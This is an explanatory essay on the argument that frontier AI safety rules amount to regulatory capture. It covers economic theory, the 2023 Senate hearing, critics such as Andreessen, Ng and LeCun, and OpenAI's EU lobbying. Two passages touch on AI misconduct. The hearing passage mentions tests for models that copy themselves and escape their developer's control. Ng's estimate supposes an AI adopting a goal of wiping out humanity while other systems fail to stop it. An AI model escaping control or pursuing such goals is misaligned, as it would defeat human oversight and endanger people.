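# The Regulatory-Capture Argument Against Frontier AI Safety Rules and Its Use by Policymakers

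## What the capture argument claims

Regulatory capture is the process by which regulation comes to serve the regulated industry, or some firms in it, instead of the public. Since 2023, critics of almost every proposal to regulate the most advanced AI systems have made a version of this accusation, referred to here as the capture argument. They claim that large AI companies promote fear of catastrophe to win rules that hold back smaller competitors and developers who give their models away. The computer scientists Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun made the argument early, venture capital investors repeated it, and senior US officials later used it as a reason to oppose legislation.

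The argument bundles together several claims about motives, markets, lobbying and good policy. Some of them could be true while others are false.

### The economics behind the word

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that industries generally acquire regulation for themselves and that it operates mainly for their benefit. Stigler treated the state's power to coerce as a resource and listed four things an industry might want from it: cash subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, measures against substitute products, and price-fixing. Control over entry is often worth more than cash because a subsidy attracts newcomers who share it. Stigler noted that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new trunk airlines since it was created in 1938. Licensing is an effective barrier to entry because working without a licence is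 a crime.

Stigler's article never contains the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, and its evidence is weaker than its fame suggests. In Stigler's statistical test of which occupations obtained licensing laws early, more than half of the coefficients were not significant. A retrospective in ProMarket lists overclaiming as the article's first weakness. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises a softer reading by the economist Sam Peltzman, in which a rule can improve health or safety on balance and still favour big firms. Drug approval is one example, since large companies can bear the cost of proving a drug safe more easily than small innovators can.

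Later scholars also widened the concept. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. A rule that companies lobbied for is therefore not capture if it serves the public. Weak rules, missing rules and poor federal rules that displace state ones can all qualify, though most commentators on AI mean only Stigler's kind, in which established firms back strict rules to keep others out. The 17 policy experts interviewed for the paper worried chiefly about too little regulation, but they came from academia, government and civil society, so industry's view is missing.

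Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) coded 100 news articles for *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* and found 249 instances of mechanisms through which companies bend policy. They report that "regulation stifles innovation" was among the most common justifications. Their work shows that "capture" can refer to opposite complaints, either that AI companies want strict rules or that they want none. They do not claim to measure how much capture occurs, so the count cannot settle which kind is more common.

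Two neighbouring ideas fit the accusation against AI companies more closely than Stigler's theory does. One is raising rivals' costs. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, observed that a dominant firm need not drive competitors out of the market. It gains if they merely become more expensive to run, and a mandatory product standard may exclude rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing. Their model gives a sufficient condition for the strategy to pay:

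ΔMC ÷ [1 + ε ÷ ((1 − s) × η)] > ΔAC

Here ΔMC is the increase in the rivals' marginal cost (the cost of one more unit), ΔAC is the increase in the dominant firm's average cost, s is the dominant firm's market share, ε measures how sharply buyers cut back when prices rise, and η measures how strongly the rivals' output responds to price. The left side is the price increase the dominant firm can collect without selling less. With a 60 percent share, ε = 1 and η = 2, it is 0.44 × ΔMC. The dominant firm therefore profits from a rule that adds $10 to the rivals' marginal cost if the rule adds less than about $4.40 to its own average cost. If buyers can easily switch to products the rule does not cover, such as foreign AI models, ε is large and the price increase shrinks towards zero.

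The formula has a limit that matters for AI, because a duty to test a model before release is mostly a fixed cost. It is the same whether the model has a thousand users or a billion, and it doesn't change marginal cost. Fixed costs instead cause some small firms to leave the market and keep others from entering. Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising rivals fixed costs*, examine this case, which the older literature had mostly overlooked.

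The other idea comes from Bruce Yandle, an economist who went to work for the US government in 1976 expecting businesses to want fewer rules, but found that some industry representatives were afraid of losing costly ones. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Yandle explained this using the example of laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign for such laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sell illegal alcohol, support them because the legal competition shuts for the day. *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) added that bootleggers care about the details of a rule. They would back a ban on Sunday sales but never a ban on Sunday drinking. Clues to their involvement are tougher standards for newcomers, exemptions for existing firms and compulsory technologies.

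R Street, a free-market think tank, has applied this theory to AI safety. It grants that many safety advocates are "undoubtedly sincere" but argues that the rules they win will still favour large firms, so the argument doesn't depend on anyone lying. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a paper on the theory's use in government, found that the phenomenon is universal and that the winning moral arguments vary with the administration in power. Opponents of AI rules can also form this kind of coalition, in which researchers who value open science make the moral case and start-up investors provide the money.

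### The terms of the dispute

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Frontier safety rules are legal duties of testing, disclosure or approval that are meant to prevent catastrophic harm from such models and apply to their developers. Licensing is the strictest form and the closest to Stigler's examples. It requires a developer to get government permission before training or releasing a model.

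Legislators usually define which models a rule covers by setting a compute threshold, a number of training calculations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) above which the rule applies. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) gives the two best-known thresholds. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ FLOP, and US Executive Order 14110, since rescinded, set a reporting threshold at 10²⁶. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) reports that fewer than ten developers appeared to have trained models above 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and that a training run of 10²⁶ cost around $100 million.

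However, Ball (2025) warns in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that today's fixed threshold will soon cover a far broader range of models, including those of smaller firms that may be unable to comply.

An open-weight model, often loosely called open source, is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A company that keeps its weights private can watch how customers use the model and cut them off. The developer of an open-weight model often cannot, Ball notes, and malicious users can strip out its safeguards. A rule requiring developers to monitor use may therefore be a modest expense for a closed developer but impossible for an open one to follow. According to *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026), open release lowers the barriers for new developers, but dominant firms can also use openness to entrench themselves.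 Not all large developers are closed. Meta, for example, built a large following by publishing the weights of its Llama models.

Preemption is federal action that overrides or forbids state laws on the same subject. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Google asking the US government for "federal pre-emption of state-level laws that affect frontier AI models", and OpenAI warning that state initiatives could impose burdensome compliance requirements. Such requests fit poorly with the idea that incumbents (the firms already strong in the market) are eager for regulation, but they fit fairly well with capture in the wider sense if whatever replaces the state laws is weaker.

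### Five claims

Someone who calls a frontier safety rule regulatory capture may be asserting any or all of the following.

1. Insincerity: the companies do not believe their own warnings.
2. Benefit: the rule would leave them better off.
3. Lobbying: they are working to get it adopted.
4. Harm: it would badly hurt open-weight developers and small rivals.
5. Rejection: legislators should therefore vote it down.

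A company that benefits from a rule isn't necessarily insincere in supporting it, though people tend to infer that it is. A drug company that profits from strict approval can also believe, correctly, that untested drugs kill people. Its profit is a reason to check its claims against other evidence. Even if a company is insincere, the danger may be real. The company could claim more danger than it believes exists and be right by accident, and people with nothing to sell may give the same warning. Insincerity matters to the extent that the case for the rule relies on the companies' word.

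A firm may also benefit from a rule it never sought. It may lobby for a rule that costs it money, out of conviction or because it expects something worse otherwise; R Street itself lists fear of harsher regulation among the motives for capture. A rule that benefits a firm doesn't necessarily harm its rivals, either. Salop and Scheffman show that where entry barriers protect an industry, a rule that raises every firm's costs can still raise the industry's profits, because customers pay higher prices.

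The step from these factual claims to rejecting the rule needs the most support. If the claims are all true, a legislator has good reason to discount the companies' testimony and read every clause with suspicion. To justify voting the rule down, the critic must also show that the safety gained is worth less than the competition lost, and that no amendment would keep most of the safety without that loss. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that critics skip this work, casually claiming capture and demanding that a rule be abandoned when reform might be enough. They add that plausibility lies "quite a distance from proof". An opponent of AI rules could answer that amendments made under lobbying pressure will be captured too. That is a serious reply, but it is a prediction about legislatures that can be checked against the record of actual bills.

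The accusers also have interests. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of corporate actors whose accusations of capture seem self-serving, citing the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and LeCun, then at Meta, among others. These interests do not make the accusation false, and OpenAI's revenue does not make its warnings false either.

### One compliance cost, two firms

The benefit to large firms and the harm to small ones both depend on how much compliance costs relative to revenue. If a rule required every developer to spend $2 million a year on testing, documentation and an outside audit, the cost would be 10% of revenue for a firm earning $20 million a year and 0.04% for one earning $5 billion. If legislators exempted firms with revenue below $500 million, the smaller firm would avoid the cost and the larger one would still bear it.

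| | Firm with $20 million | Firm with $5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| No exemption | $2 million, or 10% of revenue | $2 million, or 0.04% of revenue |
| Exemption below $500 million | Nothing | $2 million, or 0.04% of revenue |

Without the exemption, the small firm's burden is 250 times heavier as a share of revenue. If the firm earns a 10 percent profit margin, the rule takes all of it. The ratio is 250 whatever the fixed cost, but how much it matters depends on the size of that cost. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites estimates that compliance with the EU's AI Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some AI systems. Treating euros as dollars, that is 2 percent of the small firm's revenue, a burden the firm could probably survive. The real gap may be wider than the table suggests, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already run voluntary safety frameworks, and a law requiring the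 same practices would add little to their costs.

The exemption gives small firms the cost advantage, so an incumbent no longer has a reason to want the rule as a way to burden small rivals. A compute threshold has part of the same effect. A company with $20 million in revenue that trains a model at 10²⁶ FLOP needs about $100 million for the training run, so spending $2 million on compliance adds 2 percent to a bill that outside investors are already paying.

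The exemption does not prevent two kinds of harm. A start-up that builds on a larger developer's open-weight model is hurt if the rule leads that developer to stop publishing weights, even if the law treats the start-up itself generously. A licensing regime can also hurt companies more through delays than through fees.

An exemption for small firms is also weak evidence that nobody captured the rule. Stigler expected legislators to favor small firms, because these firms have more influence over legislators than over the market. Under the 1959 US oil import quotas, for example, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4 percent of their daily input, while the largest received 3.8 percent.

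### What each claim predicts

The factual claims imply different patterns of lobbying, and a real bill can show which pattern occurred.

| Claim | What should happen if it is true | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Insincerity | Companies stress catastrophic risk when a rule would burden others, and go quiet when it would bind only them | Companies accept costly duties that fall on them alone |
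| Benefit | Incumbents prefer the rule to no rule, and lose interest once small firms are exempt | Incumbents would rather have no rule, even one without exemptions |
| Lobbying | Incumbents spend money and time on licensing, low thresholds and narrow exemptions | Incumbents spend them on defeating bills, on voluntary schemes or on preemption |
| Harm | Small and open developers keep objecting after exemptions go in, and can name the clause that hurts them | Their objections fade after amendment, or come mainly from large firms and investors |

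Rejecting a bill on capture grounds is a judgment about policy, so it does not imply any prediction about what companies will do. But critics who oppose a bill because it would entrench incumbents should soften their opposition when amendments remove that effect. Critics who oppose every version have a reason other than capture, perhaps a good one.

These tests are imperfect. Incumbents have different interests, so a rule against open weights that suits OpenAI could hurt Meta. Public positions can also mislead. A company may endorse a mild bill to prevent a harsh one, or announce its support when passage is already certain. When a company took a position therefore matters as much as the position itself, especially whether it backed a bill before or after its own amendments were added.

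## The 2023 licensing proposals and the first accusations

On 16 May 2023, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee heard both the best-known request for AI licensing and a warning about regulatory capture. The witnesses were Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who had founded AI companies. Altman asked for licences. Marcus also supported a new agency, but warned that a bad one would "keep out the little players". By November, some of the field's most famous scientists were arguing publicly about regulatory capture.

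### What Altman asked for

In Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) of the hearing, Altman's plan has three parts. A new federal agency would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. Before release, a model would have to pass tests for dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and escaping its developer's control. Outside experts would then audit whether the model met the standards. Altman's suggestions for lawmakers, as reported by SiliconANGLE (2023), were slightly softer in that they offered a choice of "licensing or registration requirements" above a threshold. They also included published test results and incentives for companies to comply.

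How much the plan would burden small developers depended on where the licensing threshold was set. Altman told Senator Jon Ossoff that the easiest measure was the amount of computation used in training, though the number would have to change as algorithms improved. Altman preferred a threshold based on capabilities, such as the ability to manipulate people's behavior or beliefs or to help create new biological agents, which is harder to write but more accurate. Start-ups, individual researchers and open-source projects below the threshold would work under a different framework. Altman wanted licenses for systems approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that rivals humans in all areas, and not for the models of 2023.

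Altman also raised the competition problem without prompting. He said regulatory pressure should fall mostly on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies, and that one danger of an agency was a burden that "a company like us could handle, but a smaller one couldn't". He said small developers would still have to "comply with things", because a small model can also cause great harm.

A company whose main aim was to crush start-ups would not have asked for this, but suspicious listeners still had some grounds for their doubts. The manipulation threshold was vague enough that an agency could have applied it to almost any persuasive chatbot. When Senator Peter Welch compared AI licences to those for nuclear reactors, an industry that few start-ups enter, Altman called it a great analogy. When Senator Cory Booker asked whether it was dangerous for so few companies to build the most advanced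 models, Altman saw "benefits and danger", and said one benefit was having fewer companies to watch. The protection for open models also ended at the threshold, and a developer above it that had already published its weights could do little to obey an agency that revoked its licence.

Others at the hearing drew different lessons from the risk of capture. Marcus, who wanted a safety review like the one for new drugs, treated it as a reason to design the agency carefully. Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, said that agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate" and proposed letting people harmed by AI sue the companies instead. His proposal would have cost OpenAI more than a licence might. Hawley, the first prominent politician to use the capture argument against an AI agency, was therefore not arguing for less legal pressure on AI companies.

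IBM opposed the agency, and Montgomery asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Under questioning, Montgomery conceded that some tools might need a licence and that a tailored agency was conceivable. IBM sold to businesses and had no consumer platform, so its interests differed from OpenAI's, and the large firms did not present the senators with a common position.

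In July 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation*, an academic paper by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, developed the licensing idea more carefully. It proposed safety standards for frontier models, registration and reporting to show governments what developers were building, and enforcement powers that might include licensing. Its contributors came from universities and think tanks, but also from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so a reader worried about capture could not treat it as an independent check on what Altman had said. OpenAI had also lobbied in Brussels in 2022 for lighter duties on its general-purpose models, which is in tension with the request to Congress.

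Congress passed no licensing law. The executive order that President Biden signed on 30 October required developers to report on their largest training runs, but it contained no general requirement to get government approval for training. Some critics read it as licensing anyway. Ala Shaabana, co-founder of a foundation that supports open AI, complained in TechNewsWorld's *AI Expert Claims Big Tech Using Fear of AI* that developers would have to get their training approved by the government. Shaabana was right, though, that Meta or Google can handle paperwork more easily than a small research group.

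### The extinction statement

On 30 May, two weeks after the hearing, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) put the number of signers at more than 350. They included Altman; Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind; Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic; and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had recently left Google. Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* also listed Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, as a signer.

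In March more than 1,000 people, including Elon Musk, had signed a different letter, which asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Meyer (2023) observed that the new signers included many leading players who had not signed the March letter. That letter's pause would have stopped the companies' most important work, and Altman told the Senate that a fixed-length pause was the wrong approach. The May sentence committed its signers to nothing, so a chief executive's signature on it is weak evidence of sincerity. It is also weak evidence of a capture plan, since the sentence does not mention licences, thresholds or open models.

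Critics at first accused the signers of distraction rather than regulatory capture. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, compared the warning to shouting about a monster to distract people from data theft, energy use and bias. Goudarzi asked why anyone so frightened of a technology would keep releasing and improving it. In Bender's view, companies talk about extinction to escape rules on the products they sell now. Investors soon popularised a different explanation, that companies talk about extinction because they want rules. A company could want both strict licences for hypothetical models and no duties for existing ones. But the two accusations call for opposite remedies, and a speaker who moves between them needs to say which one the evidence supports.

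### Andreessen and Gurley

On 6 June, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave the accusation a theoretical basis in *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023). He borrowed Bruce Yandle's theory of bootleggers and Baptists but used Prohibition as the example instead of Sunday closing laws. In the AI version, the Baptists sincerely believe that AI will cause disaster. The bootleggers are chief executives who want regulators to protect them from start-ups and open source by creating "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors". Andreessen thought that the bootleggers usually win. He cited the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which reformers had wanted to deal with banks that were "too big to fail", and noted that those banks are now much larger.

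The bootlegger analogy is imperfect because a licensed AI company would profit from legal sales, whereas Prohibition's bootleggers profited from illegal ones. Altman's proposal is closer to the occupational licensing that Stigler described. Dodd-Frank is also a weaker example than it looks, because the growth of the big banks after the law passed doesn't show that the law caused it.

Andreessen also stretched the word "bootlegger", saying that anyone who takes a salary or grant from a university, think tank or activist group to "foster AI panic" is probably one. One of his supporting links leads to a Stanford University report. The literary scholar Alan Jacobs, who annotated the essay, objected that the Stanford researchers had studied both benefits and dangers and found many benefits. If being paid to hold a position makes someone a bootlegger, investors with money in AI companies are bootleggers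 too.

Andreessen argued that people who build AI and say they fear it are motivated by vanity, because confessing that your invention might end the world is a way of boasting about it. He told readers to watch what such people do and ignore what they say. To his credit, he conceded that questioning motives is not enough and went on to address the merits. He said that AI is mathematics and code, does not want anything and is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. This misses the more common worry, which is that a capable system could do enormous damage while pursuing a badly specified goal, whether or not it is alive.

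In July Andreessen repeated the theory on a podcast sponsored by his own firm, Andreessen Horowitz (Fortune, 2023). *Bill Gurley rails against regulatory capture in AI* (Mollman, 2023) described a Los Angeles conference that September where Gurley, a partner at the venture firm Benchmark, had the audience shout "Regulation is the friend of the incumbent!" Gurley quoted Stigler and then discussed Benchmark's investment in Tropos Networks, whose wireless equipment let cities offer free internet access downtown. He said that in Philadelphia, Verizon and Comcast used lobbyists to push bills through the Pennsylvania legislature that protected them from such competition, and that similar rules soon spread to other states.

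The Tropos story is a good example of capture. Gurley could name the firms, the legislature and the bills that blocked a specific competitor. The case against AI companies in 2023 lacked this kind of evidence. Gurley showed the audience a newspaper headline about Altman's testimony and said that incumbents were "spreading a negative open-source message" in meetings with officials because open models were their biggest threat.

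There was better evidence for that second point than the headline. In March, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had explained why the company no longer published its models. He thought it would eventually be easy to cause great harm with them, but admitted, in remarks that Mollman quoted, that safety was "not yet as salient a reason" as competition. In May somebody leaked a memo attributed to a Google researcher, who warned that open-source AI was "quietly eating our lunch". So people inside the leading firms did regard open models as rivals. This establishes a motive for using the law against open developers, which Gurley and Andreessen had mostly assumed, but neither source shows anyone planning to do so.

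### Ng's case against licensing

Andrew Ng, a prominent scientist, took up an argument that investors had made until then. Ng co-founded Google Brain, served as chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu and taught machine learning at Stanford, where Altman was a student. In an interview that the Australian Financial Review published on 30 October 2023, Ng said that some large companies "would rather not have to try to compete with open source" and were therefore "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". In remarks carried by Business Insider, he added that this fear had become "a weapon for lobbyists" seeking laws that would badly damage the open-source community. SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023) quoted him as saying that two bad ideas, that AI could make humans extinct and that burdensome licensing is the way to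 make it safe, combine into a "massively, colossally dumb idea".

Ng's interview became famous for the accusation, but he gave better reasons in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, where he distinguished a technology from its applications. In his example, an electric motor is a technology, while blenders and electric cars are applications, and governments can decide what makes a blender or a car safe. A 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a 2-horsepower one, but either could power a laboratory that makes a biological weapon, so he argued that it makes sense to regulate weapons and medical devices but not to regulate motors by horsepower. Ng thought that judging AI models by the computation used to train them repeats the horsepower mistake, since small and large models can both give bad medical advice or spread disinformation.

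Ng supported some regulation. He wanted rules for medical AI, lending software and self-driving cars, and stricter duties for companies with more users, because a chatbot with 100 million users can do more harm than a project with 100. He also wanted a law requiring large platforms to show researchers and journalists what their products do, and more money for government agencies to study catastrophic risks. These duties would fall mainly on big companies, whereas he feared that licences and heavy reporting requirements would "pull up the ladder" behind firms that were already established.

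The horsepower comparison works better against a compute threshold than against the capability threshold that Altman said he preferred, because a rule about models that can help create new pathogens doesn't depend on their size. Ng would still object that a capability is not an application. The disagreement is then about who can stop the harm. A hospital regulator can reject a bad diagnostic tool, but no regulator approves a terrorist group's products, so if a model gave such a group serious help, its developer might be the last party in a practical position to intervene. Ng replied that the help is not serious. Most of the biologists he had consulted thought biological weapons would remain hard to make even with AI, because laboratory work is the obstacle. He added that if this changed, a burst of cheap new cures from drug companies would give early warning.

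On extinction itself, Ng wrote "I just don't get it". He had sought out people who held the worry and found their arguments vague, and he compared the demand to disprove them to a demand to prove that radio waves from Earth will never attract hostile aliens. He offered instead a method, which is to list the steps that a catastrophe requires, estimate each one and multiply. For a takeover within 100 years his illustration was:

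- a leading AI system adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity: less than 1 in 1,000
- other leading systems fail to spot or stop it: less than 1 in 100
- it gains the means to kill everyone: less than 1 in 100

The product is 1 in 10,000,000 per century, or about one extinction every billion years. Ng called the figures hypothetical and some of the assumptions debatable, but believed the true risk was vanishingly small.

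The method is useful, but its result is so sensitive to the inputs that a reader could accept the arithmetic and still disagree with Ng by several orders of magnitude. If each step has a probability of 1 in 10, the result is 1 in 1,000, ten thousand times higher than his. Each probability also needs to be conditional on the earlier steps. If one leading system goes wrong because of a flaw in how everybody trains such systems, the others may share the flaw, and the second probability could be far above 1 in 100. Ng based the first estimate partly on the good behavior of the systems of 2023, whereas the people who worry are mostly thinking about much more capable ones.

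Ng was more careful about motives in writing than in the interview. In *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, a letter in his newsletter The Batch, he did not doubt that many people with these worries are sincere. He then listed others who gain from fear: people who earn speaking fees, nonprofits that raise funds, and legislators who look tough on technology companies. About a year later, in *The Psychology of AI Doom*, also in The Batch, he accused companies that train large models of pushing governments to burden their competitors. But he added that the motives behind any particular person's actions "are hard to guess" and that he preferred to argue about the effects of policies. He thus came close to abandoning the insincerity claim while keeping the claims about lobbying and harm.

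### LeCun names names

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta and, like Hinton, known as one of the "godfathers" of modern AI, went further than Ng, who had spoken of "large tech companies". In an X post quoted by Futurism, LeCun wrote that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were "doing massive corporate lobbying" and attempting "a regulatory capture of the AI industry". He warned that if they succeeded, a small number of companies would control AI. He also blamed a "superiority complex" among leading companies that trust only themselves to develop AI safely, according to The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown*.

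The replies came quickly. Hinton wrote that Ng's theory did not fit the fact that Hinton had left Google so that he could speak freely about the threat. Musk told Ng that the danger lay in "giant supercomputer clusters that cost billions of dollars", not in "some startup in a garage", which is in effect an argument for a high compute threshold. Musk had launched his own AI company, xAI, in July, so he had an interest too, though such a rule would also bind xAI if it grew. According to NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over 'fearmongering' claim*, Hassabis told CNBC that Google DeepMind was not seeking regulatory capture, but a denial from the accused is weak evidence.

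Hinton's case matters more, but only against the charge that the scientists are insincere, because he gave up a position at a large company to issue his warning. His departure doesn't show that companies aren't exploiting him. In a post reproduced in Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023), LeCun told Hinton that he and Yoshua Bengio were "inadvertently helping" people who want to protect their business by banning open research and open models. Bengio, a deep-learning pioneer at the University of Montreal, had never joined a large technology company. LeCun thus cast both men as Baptists. Proof that the scientists are sincere doesn't refute this version of the capture argument, which depends instead on proof of the lobbying.

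On 31 October, the day before the British government's AI Safety Summit opened at Bletchley Park, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, published a joint statement on AI safety and openness. The signers included LeCun, Ng and Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal. They accepted that open models carry risks, but called it "naive at best, dangerous at worst" to think that tight proprietary control is the only way to prevent large-scale harm.

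Some in this camp, including Whittaker, had no investments to protect. She and Andreessen both rejected the fear of existential risk but agreed on almost nothing else. She had described belief in that risk as a "quasi-religious ideology" that large companies use to promote their products, and she shared Bender's view that it distracts from present harms such as copyright theft and lost jobs.

### Did the companies believe their own warnings?

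The best evidence that the fear was sincere dates from before anyone had much to gain. In February 2015, months before the founding of OpenAI, Altman wrote on a personal blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". There was no licensing bill to influence at the time and no open-weight rival to suppress. The Obsolete Newsletter, written by a freelance journalist who covers the industry, collected this and similar remarks in December 2024 and argued that what the founders said a decade earlier probably comes close to their real views. An employee at one of the leading companies also told the journalist that, in private conversations with "basically everyone relevant", the worry was usually genuine, though this is the account of one anonymous source with a stake in the matter. Marcus, often a critic of OpenAI, sat beside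 Altman at the hearing and later said the sincerity of Altman's fear was "very apparent physically". Such impressions should count for little, though Marcus had no reason to flatter Altman.

The newsletter's record of public statements suggests that leaders of other large technology companies mostly did not join in the talk of extinction. They would be expected to if such talk served large technology companies in general.

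| Executive | What they said about the danger |
|---|---|
| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | June 2023: "not at all worried about AGI showing up" |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | 2016: fear of an AI takeover is "more hysterical" than valid. April 2024: nothing the field would build in the next year comes close to such risks |
| Jeff Bezos, Amazon | 2018: the idea of an AI overlord is "overhyped" |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | November 2023: has never worried about the technology |
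| Tim Cook, Apple | June 2023: called for regulation, did not answer on extinction |
| Sundar Pichai, Google | April 2023: the downside is that at some point "humanity loses control of the technology" |
| Elon Musk, xAI | Has warned of existential risk for more than a decade |

This shows that "Big Tech" as a whole was not spreading fear. It is weaker evidence against LeCun's narrower charge, which concerned OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Huang sells chips to everybody and would lose money if regulators slowed training, so his calm is consistent with self-interest. Microsoft was OpenAI's main backer and stood to share in any advantage that licences gave OpenAI, yet Nadella dismissed the worry while his own technology chief signed the extinction statement. That split is some evidence against a coordinated campaign.

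On the other side, Altman's warnings became milder as OpenAI grew. In November 2023 he said "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct", and the only specific downside in his September 2024 essay was labor market disruption. By May 2025, according to Fortune (2025), his Senate testimony was "worlds away" from the licensing proposal of two years earlier. Amodei, whom the newsletter describes as among the most genuinely worried, published a 14,000-word essay in October 2024 on how well things could go.

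One reader inferred in a comment on the newsletter that Altman had talked up the danger while doing so attracted money and support to a company that presented itself as safety-minded, then dropped the subject when it threatened profits. The newsletter's author largely accepted that this could have happened, while guessing that Altman had meant what he wrote in 2015. The same record fits a man who changed his mind, or one who still worries but has lawyers and investors to answer to, and outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right. The timing does contradict the simplest form of the capture argument, in which companies warn of extinction more loudly as they gain market share to defend, because Altman warned less in 2025 than in 2015 even though OpenAI had far more to defend.

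For a legislator, the sincerity of three chief executives matters less than whether people without their interests share the concern. How many of the 350 signers had no stake in a large laboratory depends on whether research grants, shares and former jobs count as a stake, but surveys offer a wider sample. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, was 5 percent. Depending on the question's wording, 38 to 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. In a smaller 2025 survey by Severin Field, 78 percent of 111 AI experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

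The median of 5 percent is 500,000 times Ng's illustrative figure, although it covers a broader outcome. It doesn't measure the danger itself. Only about 15 percent of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues invited took part, worried people may have been more likely to respond, and Ng had objected in advance to averaging opinions on this subject, arguing that people overestimate tiny probabilities that they can picture vividly. But the surveys are evidence against the claim that companies manufactured the concern to win regulation, because it was common among researchers in general. Most of them would gain nothing from a licensing regime, and some would find their own work harder under one.

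The accusers had interests of their own. Andreessen Horowitz and Benchmark make money when start-ups overtake established companies, a point Mollman made about Gurley's talk. Ng's AI Fund invests in young AI companies, one of which he mentioned in the letter about exaggerated fear, and he has described himself as "strongly pro open source". LeCun's employer published the weights of Llama, the practice licensing threatened most directly. He later made the same charge against Anthropic, saying it used fears of AI-driven cyberattacks to win rules against open models (The Decoder, *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*).

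LeCun's record, like Altman's, can be read in two ways. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings about AI, and brought several Facebook researchers, including LeCun. Metz writes that Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do the world harm with AI. LeCun's scepticism therefore predates Llama by about nine years, which suggests that it is sincere. The meeting also shows that a large technology company once thought talk of AI catastrophe could lead governments to regulate the company, and wanted such talk toned down.

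## The EU AI Act and the British parliamentary inquiry

The American debate of 2023 was about a licensing law that nobody had drafted, but the European Union already had a bill, the AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed in April 2021. By 2023 the European Parliament and the member governments were arguing over particular clauses, so companies had to tell officials which ones they wanted changed. Freedom-of-information requests later revealed some of those conversations, providing the kind of lobbying evidence that Andreessen, Gurley and LeCun lacked.

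### What OpenAI asked for in Brussels

The Commission's draft regulated AI mainly by use. Software for hiring or education, for example, could count as "high risk", and its provider would then have to meet strict requirements for transparency, traceability and human oversight. A model like OpenAI's GPT-3 did not fit this scheme well because it has no fixed use. Some lawmakers wanted to treat such general-purpose systems as high risk regardless of use.

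*OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023), published in TIME, reports from documents that OpenAI opposed classing general-purpose AI systems as high risk by default. Three employees raised this concern with Commission officials in June 2022. In September the company sent a seven-page white paper, which argued that "by itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system". OpenAI asked officials to drop an amendment that would have classed a system as high risk if its text or images could pass for human work. It also wanted permission to update models quickly for safety reasons without waiting for a long official assessment, and narrower categories for education and employment, so that drafting a job description, or exam questions for a teacher to check, would not count as high risk.

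OpenAI got most of this. The version that Parliament approved on 14 June 2023 left out the amendment and put "foundation models" in a separate category with a shorter list of duties: preventing illegal output, disclosing copyrighted training material and assessing risks. OpenAI told TIME that it had supported the separate category. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights. Microsoft and Google had lobbied in the same direction, however, so it is unclear how much OpenAI's lobbying affected the outcome.

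Microsoft and Google wanted the strictest duties to fall on companies that apply AI to risky uses, not on those that build the general models. This would have moved costs from some of the world's largest firms to their often smaller customers. A start-up selling a hiring tool built on GPT-3 would have had to answer for a model it could not inspect. Incumbents stood to gain at the expense of small firms, but through lighter rules for themselves, whereas the capture argument predicts that they will seek strict rules for everyone.

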